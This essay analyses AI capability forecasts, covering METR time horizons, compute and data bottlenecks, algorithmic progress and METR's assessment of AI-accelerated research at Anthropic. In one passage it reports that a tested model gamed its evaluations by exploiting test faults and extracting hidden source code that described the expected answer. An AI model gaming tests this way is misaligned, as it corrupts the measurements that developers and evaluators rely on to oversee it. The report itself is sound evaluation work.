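If that explains the acceleration since 2024, the acceleration was a temporary growth shift. Extending the 88.6-day slope for several years would then give a wrong forecast, even if total compute kept growing as before. The 196.5-day slope would also be wrong at first, because it would be too slow. A damped trend, which starts fast and then slows, fits this explanation better than either line.

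### What METR has measured since

METR warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it had too few of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than separate 16 hours from 167, so one new model above the old trend line is very weak evidence that the trend has changed.

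Cheating has made time-horizon estimates harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release and caught it exploiting faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

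In November METR published results from a wider set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these results as evidence that progress is fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

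For a comparison with real work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses internal data to estimate how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Drawing a curve like METR's through the two figures for each month gives a rough time horizon. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% result is much less certain because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks. But it agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Naam argues that at 80% success OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October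 than METR's trend would predict.

The answer depends on how reliable the AI has to be. At 50% reliability, the results on real research tasks look like a level shift, with growth similar to METR's but a horizon at least seven times shorter. That would delay every milestone by at least 8 months on METR's fastest trend and 18 months on its slowest. At 80% reliability, there may also be a growth shift, which would make the delay keep getting longer. The 80% result matters more for predicting when AI will replace researchers, though there is less evidence for it.

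### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a rule for how much a compute slowdown should change the trend. They begin with two equations:

1. Y = F(AC). The time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, which is training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. They don't assume any particular form for F.
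2. dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, E. Because β is positive, a given amount of experimental compute adds a smaller percentage improvement as algorithms get better.

Now write y, c, a and e for the growth rates of Y, C, A and E. The first equation gives:

y = γ(c + a)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same.

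The second equation makes the growth rate of algorithms, a, proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow at the same rate, which requires λe = βa. If algorithms improve faster than this, the ratio falls and slows them down. If they improve more slowly, it rises. Growth therefore settles at:

a = (λ/β)e

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months when compute is growing as fast as it has been. They also assume that companies keep the same split between training and experiments, so that c and e both equal the growth rate of total research compute. Substituting gives:

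y = γ(1 + λ/β)c

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. The multiplier γ(1 + λ/β) must then have been constant too, and if it stays constant:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months, or 1.71 times a year, while compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings. If compute growth slows to one doubling a year, the horizon doubles (1.71 / 2) × 1 = 0.86 times a year, or once every 14 months. Going from 16 to 167 hours then takes 47 months instead of 24.

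Other estimates offer a rough check on the multiplier. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The multiplier is then 0.45 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.9, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as compute. On their chart of OpenAI's models, the lines for horizon and compute have nearly the same slope.

### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, as the model implies, a chart of time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should be a straight line for any group of models that use the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes small and large versions that the developer trained in much the same way.

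The researchers fitted one slope to 30 data points and let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²). The trend flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which wastes some of the largest model's compute. Counting only the compute that an efficiently trained model would have needed raised the figure to 94.9%. The slope implies that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

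This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from two model families and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. A curve that flattens fits slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. If that curve is right, each further increase in compute adds less, and a slowdown in compute growth delays progress more. In their forecast, for example, the delay to one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

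A larger gap is that the test holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether more experimental compute leads to better algorithms. By the estimates above, that link accounts for 0.95 / 1.95, or nearly half, of compute's effect on the horizon. The only support for it in the data is that experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency both grew steadily over the same years, as did many other things, including the number of researchers.

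Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding researchers to the model, so that research output depends on both compute and staff, with a weight of 0.67 on staff. In this version, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff has grown much more slowly than its compute and so accounts for little of the trend.

### The delays, and what has overtaken them

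To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. The projections have compute growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slowing. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Under these assumptions, AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than previously forecast, because it was already further off and slower growth delays distant milestones more.

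Several of the inputs are now out of date. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025. A seven-month doubling time would have taken the best models to 7 hours by March 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. From there, even the slowest of METR's three trends reaches one-month tasks in January 2028. A slowdown that began in 2028 would therefore come too late to affect that milestone, which the original forecast delayed by four years. It could still delay later milestones, including one-month tasks at 80% reliability.

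OpenAI's plans have also grown, though how much depends on what one counts. The Information's headline put the computing bill at $350 billion. In late 2025 chief executive Sam Altman spoke of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and in February 2026 CNBC reported a target of about $600 billion by 2030. A larger total doesn't necessarily mean a shorter delay, because the rule depends on the growth rate. If OpenAI spends the extra money early, its compute will reach a higher level sooner but may grow more slowly afterward.

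The past trend is uncertain as well. This table shows the months needed to go from 16 to 167 hours if compute growth halves immediately:

| Trend fitted to models since | Compute growth unchanged | Compute growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22 months | 44 months |
| 2023 | 14.5 months | 29 months |
| 2024 | 10 months | 20 months |

Halving compute growth on the fastest trend gives almost the same forecast as leaving compute growth unchanged on the slowest. People who debate compute before agreeing on a window for the trend could easily be focusing on the smaller uncertainty. The rule also assumes that the horizon grew at a constant rate. If horizon growth really sped up in 2024 while compute growth stayed the same, the multiplier changed and may change again.

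### Can progress speed up when compute growth doesn't?

The main version of the model has no role for researchers, human or AI, in improving algorithms. It therefore rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say so and present their forecast as conditional on this assumption.

The best evidence against the assumption is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the reason, and attributed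 most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

If that is right, capability growth at one company doubled without any change in the formula's driver that would explain it, and the rule would have missed this completely. But the finding doesn't show that software could keep accelerating without more chips, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, though none of them explains why it has lasted. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

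An OpenAI survey also suggests that compute remains the tighter limit. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Taken literally, these answers mean that the two losses would hurt about equally. In the version of the model that includes staff, that implies a weight of about 0.4 on staff instead of 0.67, so compute would matter more than Whitfill and colleagues allowed. Hypothetical trades give only a crude estimate of this weight, but a value below 0.67 is plausible.

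Wiblin argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that if a company automated its researchers, it would have far more ideas to test but hardly any more chips to test them on, so compute would become an even tighter limit. If so, the proportional rule could work badly while AI is taking over research and better afterwards. For now, a forecaster can use the rule to estimate the effect of a compute slowdown, but its dates are not an unconditional forecast.

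### Is growth in compute slowing?

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, argued in 2025 that a slowdown was likely. Investors don't know how much money a vastly larger computer would earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and look at the results before paying for the next one. As the steps get bigger, each one takes longer to build:

| Investment in compute | What has to happen | Estimated lead time |
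|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

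That five-year delay depends on how the extra time adds up. A trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase added one year only once, the cluster would arrive around 2032. Epoch AI gets 2035 because its delays accumulate as compute grows. The article also mentions eight months per tenfold increase in one place, and says the true figure could be four months.

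The effect on time horizons would be smaller than the five-year delay suggests. To reach a trillion dollars in 2035, the value of OpenAI's compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. But the price of compute has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade, according to Wiblin, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much every year. If that continues, the amount of compute would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of 3.1-fold. Compute would then double about a third less often, which by the rule of Whitfill and colleagues would lengthen a 7-month doubling time for time horizons to about 10 months.

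More recent figures don't yet show a slowdown. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that the world's available AI compute was tripling every year. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, up 77% from 2025. When Edelman and Ho wrote, the largest AI data centre they knew of was xAI's Colossus, which used about 300 megawatts. In September 2026 Epoch ranked its successor, Colossus 2, as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts.

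Investors also have less reason to wait than they did in 2025. Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% over six months. Investors therefore have much clearer evidence of returns than Edelman and Ho expected at this stage, which weakens the first half of their argument.

The second half, about physical limits, has held up better. The cost of renting an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although older chips normally get cheaper. Wiblin takes this as a sign that demand is growing even faster than supply. If new chips also cost more, some of the 77% rise in spending is going toward higher prices, and compute is growing less than one would infer from the spending.

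He also points out that the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year, so AI has been taking a growing share of the world's chips from phones, games consoles and ordinary computers. By 2030 the AI industry is on track to use a very large fraction of all the chips and memory produced. After that, AI compute could grow only as fast as chip production and chip design allow.

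### Who has already included the slowdown?

Unlike the factory closure, a compute slowdown later this decade is a suspected driver shift that nobody has announced. METR's review of Anthropic found no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, but Infobae notes that METR wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its view of these obstacles several times during the work.

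The same evidence of a slowdown should move some forecasts more than others, because some already include one. A straight line through METR's data includes no slowdown. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* warns that bottlenecks might slow compute growth around 2030 and advises against extending the lines much beyond one-month tasks. Wiblin already expects progress to slow around 2030 if AI hasn't automated its own research by then, so lowering his forecast because of a chip shortage would count the shortage twice.

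Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2032 if compute keeps growing at its present rate and a 35% chance if that rate halves in 2029. If news raises the chance of a slowdown to 70%, the forecast should be 42.5%. That is 5 percentage points lower than a forecast based on a 50% chance of a slowdown, and 17.5 points lower than one based on no slowdown. A forecast for 2027 wouldn't need to change, because the slowdown would start later.

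So for now, it makes sense to add a scenario with a stated probability and partially adjust the central forecast for the 2030s. The forecaster should make the rest of the adjustment if capacity growth actually falls, for example if the world's AI compute only doubles in each of two consecutive years instead of tripling. Companies might also choose to use less compute, but that policy decision raises different questions.

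### Running out of text

Forecasters have worried about data for longer than about compute. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers use more of it each year while the supply grows slowly. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with 2024 as the central date. In 2024, they revised the estimate to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

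The forecast shifted by four years because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful for training as books and scientific papers, and that training a language model on the same text several times could still improve it. In the terms used earlier, Villalobos and colleagues changed their model of the data. The supply of text hadn't suddenly increased, and the shift wasn't evidence that developers were using text more slowly.

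The size of the stock also affects such a forecast less than one might expect. If training sets grow 2.5-fold a year, finding ten times as much usable text delays exhaustion by only two and a half years. Changes in how fast developers use text have a much larger effect, and since 2024 developers have shifted much of their effort to methods that need less text.

One method is to train on *synthetic data*, text that another model has written. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade if each generation learns only from the output of the previous one. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that developers can largely avoid this degradation by adding synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. Synthetic data can therefore add to the supply of training text, but these results don't show that it could replace human text.

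Reinforcement learning changes the problem more, because the model produces its own training material by attempting tasks. The developer needs a large supply of tasks with answers that software can check. Wiblin credits more data, more compute and this kind of training for the jump in AI agents' abilities in late 2025. Suitable tasks are plentiful in coding and mathematics, but less so in choosing a research direction or running a business, where success can take months to appear and people may disagree about it.

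The shortage may therefore be moving from text to checkable tasks. How much this matters depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others, which Wiblin says outsiders still know very little about. METR found that models were poor at designing evaluations, which suggests that the carry-over has been weak so far, but one round of tests can't show whether the gap between checkable tasks and others is closing. If it isn't, the forecast date for fully automated research could move years later while the forecast for coding ability stays the same.

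The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has no separate variable for data and in effect assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. In the version by Eli Lifland, a member of the project, the median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Lifland used his judgement to move his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data bottlenecks that it leaves out.

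Readers can see from this how large he thinks the omitted effects are, but the year and a half combines both reasons. If synthetic data worked well, a reader couldn't tell whether to subtract three months or fifteen. Lifland could fix this by publishing a separate figure for each reason, as the town's forecaster did with the housing estate, even if each was only a guess.

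## How should AI forecasts move when AI research itself speeds up?

Effective compute grows when companies use more chips or when researchers find algorithms that get more out of each chip. *Algorithmic progress* is the rate of the second improvement. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that took 900 units of compute to train in 2024 would take 300 in 2025 and 100 in 2026. Until recently, people did nearly all of this research. AI models now write much of the code and help to run the experiments, so algorithmic progress, which forecasters used to extrapolate at a steady rate, may be speeding up.

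### How fast were algorithms improving before?

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithmic progress was to begin with, so it is hard to tell whether it has sped up. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012, a nearly threefold reduction each year. In late 2025 Aaron Scher put the rate as high as 60-fold a year.

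Much of the gap arises because they measured different things. Scher compared the benchmark scores of finished models, so his figure also includes gains from better training data and later stages of training. He measured how quickly developers match an ability that someone has already demonstrated, which is usually easier than reaching it first.

How much a research speed-up matters depends on how fast algorithms were already improving. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they account for 44% of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. If they improve 60-fold, they account for 75%. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would make effective compute grow 1.44 times as fast in the first case and 1.75 times as fast in the second.

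In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) investigated where past gains came from. Epoch's estimate implies a total compute saving of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed innovations from a small modern model to see how much compute each one saved. Together these explained less than a tenfold saving, and published results for other innovations added a further factor of less than ten. Most of the 22,000-fold saving remained unexplained.

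They then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the known innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold reduction in the compute needed, most of it from the switch to transformers.

So one invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose a new design halves the compute a small model needs, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in size. A company that makes its models a thousand times larger will see the saving rise from 2-fold to 16-fold without another invention. If it stops scaling up, that part of its algorithmic progress stops too. A compute slowdown would then slow algorithmic progress directly, as well as through the shortage of experiments that Whitfill and colleagues model.

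This is also a reason to doubt that AI researchers could speed up progress much by testing thousands of ideas on small models. But the result depends on a long extrapolation, and it covers the years before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. An AI researcher might also discover something as important as the transformer.

### Later dates in December, earlier ones in April

The AI Futures Project published four revisions between December 2025 and November 2026, with enough detail to show what caused each one. The first, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

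Events explain only part of that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wrote that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the *AI 2027* scenario and that his own date was now around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less than the old model had assumed, in the period before AI could fully automate coding. METR's findings at Anthropic would challenge this new assumption eleven months later.

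In April the forecasts shifted back to earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's went from 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, none of which is a known change in a driver. METR had released its new task set and tested three more models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

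In a simplified calculation, Kokotajlo's faster doubling time brings the forecast forward by about 19 months, and his lower requirement by about 6 more. The calculation assumes that the 80% horizon starts at one hour and that a year of work is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years then takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year cuts that to 44 months. The group's own model gives earlier dates than these because it lets growth speed up over time.

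The 19 months are hard to classify because METR's new tasks changed the measure and the newly tested models provided new outcome data. Some of the faster growth may also have come from AI helping with research, but no one had measured that yet.

### Extrapolating the coding speed-up

Time horizons are limited for this purpose because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on the *coding speed-up*, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. It subtracts one because a speed-up of 1 means that AI isn't helping.

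If u is the speed-up today and U is the speed-up that an Automated Coder would provide, then:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 today and 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, with a doubling time of 5 months. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

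The next table changes one input at a time, using other figures mentioned in the update.

| Input changed | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up at the milestone is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The date depends much more on today's speed-up than on the requirement of 20. The requirement is uncertain because no one has seen an Automated Coder, but raising it to 32 delays the date by less than four months. Today's speed-up ought to be measurable. The figure of 4 is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04 is the bottom of the range in a METR study. METR thinks that range was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

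The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

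The group argues that staff may exaggerate how much AI speeds them up, but that this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration is growing. That is true if, for example, people always report twice the real gain. But if they always overstate their total speed by a quarter, a reported speed of 1.25 times normal means no gain at all, and the early part of the trend disappears. Surveys from a period when AI helped only a little are therefore a poor starting point for an exponential trend.

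The August dates moved only modestly. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Lifland's was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's, published for the first time, was January 2029. Kokotajlo took some confidence from getting nearly the same answer with the speed-up, revenue and time-horizon methods. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs for each method.

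The same update compared events with *AI 2027* and found them moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. It also stated for the first time that all the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. The forecasters had previously applied this assumption inconsistently, so part of the change since April may reflect the changed assumption.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November 2026, most public evidence about AI's effect on research came from the AI companies themselves. METR tried to check this evidence from inside Anthropic, and published its assessment on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, staff numbers, computing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team didn't test the unreleased models itself.

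METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one growth rate to models from before October 2025 and another to later models. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The scores of unreleased models made a lasting shift in growth look more plausible than a one-time shift in level. With public models alone, Claude Mythos Preview could have been a single jump, after which growth returned to normal. Anthropic's estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. It rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models, dating each from the day most staff could use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

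The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers only errors in the models' scores. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 would be misleading.

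METR's overall judgement was a rough doubling, with factors of 1.3 and 3 also plausible. This judgement covered only well-specified tasks, and the team disagreed about it internally. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. For late 2025, it thought other causes had probably played a large role, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. In Slack polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

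A doubling of the company's overall pace would be much more impressive than a doubling of its staff's productivity. Suppose algorithms used to account for 44% of progress, and AI has raised the overall pace to 1.7 times its old level while compute growth hasn't changed. Algorithms must then be improving about 2.6 times as fast as before. If staff have a weight of 0.4 in research output, as OpenAI's survey implied, each researcher would have to be about 11 times as productive. That makes the Slack answers less absurd than they appear, although with a weight of 0.67 each researcher would have to be only about 4 times as productive.

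### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

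That argument is reasonable for a description of a new training method but weaker for a growth rate, since competitors learn little from hearing that some unnamed efficiency measure has doubled. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was about methods and how much was about growth rates.

METR's conclusion differed less from Anthropic's earlier statements than the news coverage suggested. In August Anthropic had publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, thought this more likely too high than too low, and added that the total might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In September, in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 and still did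 not claim a sustained doubling.

People pay attention to the factor of 2 because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A forecaster should react almost identically to factors of 1.97 and 2.0, even though crossing a threshold can matter a great deal for safety rules.

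METR's independence is also open to question. It takes no payment from AI companies, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR's updated policy would require that person to step aside. METR also needs AI companies' cooperation to do such work.

It's unclear which way this would bias the result. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also just called for the industry to slow down, which is easier to justify if progress is accelerating. On the other hand, a company has little reason to want an outsider to find that it has crossed its own safety threshold.

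### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

Five days later the AI Futures Project published its largest revision of the year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated METR's findings into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. Adding 80% of the 0.9 increase to 1 gives the same figure.

The update's main milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI good enough that a company would prefer a team of automated researchers to the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. The new medians fell between May and November 2027. The update also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

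Kokotajlo's date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved earlier by more than a year. A reader who compared the new date with his August date of November 2027 for an Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone, could easily think his forecast had hardly changed.

The group used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
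| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's existing model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

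*Research taste* is skill at choosing which experiments to run. An AI that lacks it could write flawless code and still waste most of a company's compute on poor experiments.

The methods share much of their data, so the broad agreement among their results is weaker evidence than it appears. Several depend on Anthropic's reports about its own staff and models, and if those reports overstate how much AI is helping, all of those forecasts are too early. The forecast based on reported speed-up is the latest of the six, even though staff probably exaggerate the speed-up. The group considers its exponential assumption too conservative, which would explain the late date.

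The last method needs the most caution. The group's model simulates many possible futures, and the group kept only those with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 and took their median. But even Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. The remaining runs are therefore unusual and needed extreme settings to reach that speed-up. If the model is missing something about how AI helps research, forecasts based on those settings may be wrong.

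When the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, they gave later dates, because runs that pass only the November test have typically grown faster than that. The authors looked for the fault in their model but reached no strong conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and said that modelling errors were possible but unlikely to change the main conclusions.

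Here is what lay behind each of the four revisions:

| Revision | Driver shift | New measurement | Changed model or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025: later | None identified | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* | Less research speed-up before full coding automation |
| April 2026: earlier | None identified | New METR tasks and models | Shorter doubling time, lower requirement for an Automated Coder |
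| August 2026: slightly earlier | None identified | Reported coding speed-up and revenue | Two added methods, time allowed for retraining models |
| November 2026: much earlier | AI appears to be speeding up research by about 1.7 times | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Simple extrapolations, and the old model filtered to fit |

The November revision is the only one that responds to a claimed change in a driver. According to METR, the acceleration it measured had already been under way for about a year, so some of April's surprisingly fast progress may have been part of it. A forecaster who adds a research speed-up to a trend fitted to 2026 data could therefore count some of that speed-up twice.

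### Should the forecasters have moved sooner?

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that research is accelerating but thinks people should have known already. The September document for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, six weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's staff were surprised. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

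In a second post, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He worries that people who moved their forecasts too little for months are now moving them too far. He advises making plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

He is right that the revision was partly late. A forecaster who gave a 4% chance to 1.7 in August had reason to revise in September, when Anthropic published 1.5 as a lower figure. But METR's report added information, because a claim about a company is stronger evidence when it comes from an outside team with access to the company's data than from the company itself, even if the team can't publish that data. And the unreleased models, which made a growth shift look more likely than a jump, weren't publicly known in September.

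Others drew more alarming conclusions. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones, which quotes both, notes that even most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be a few years away.

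Cotra uses "naively" to describe what follows from extending a trend, which is different from her median. The opinions of Cotra, Christiano and the AI Futures Project also don't independently confirm METR's result, because all three were responding, at least in part, to the same evidence.

### Is the speed-up happening elsewhere?

If AI were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, we would expect a similar effect at other companies with similar models. The early evidence is mixed. Mother Jones reports that a study OpenAI published in November found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to METR's. OpenAI's staff still valued AI highly, and many used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day.

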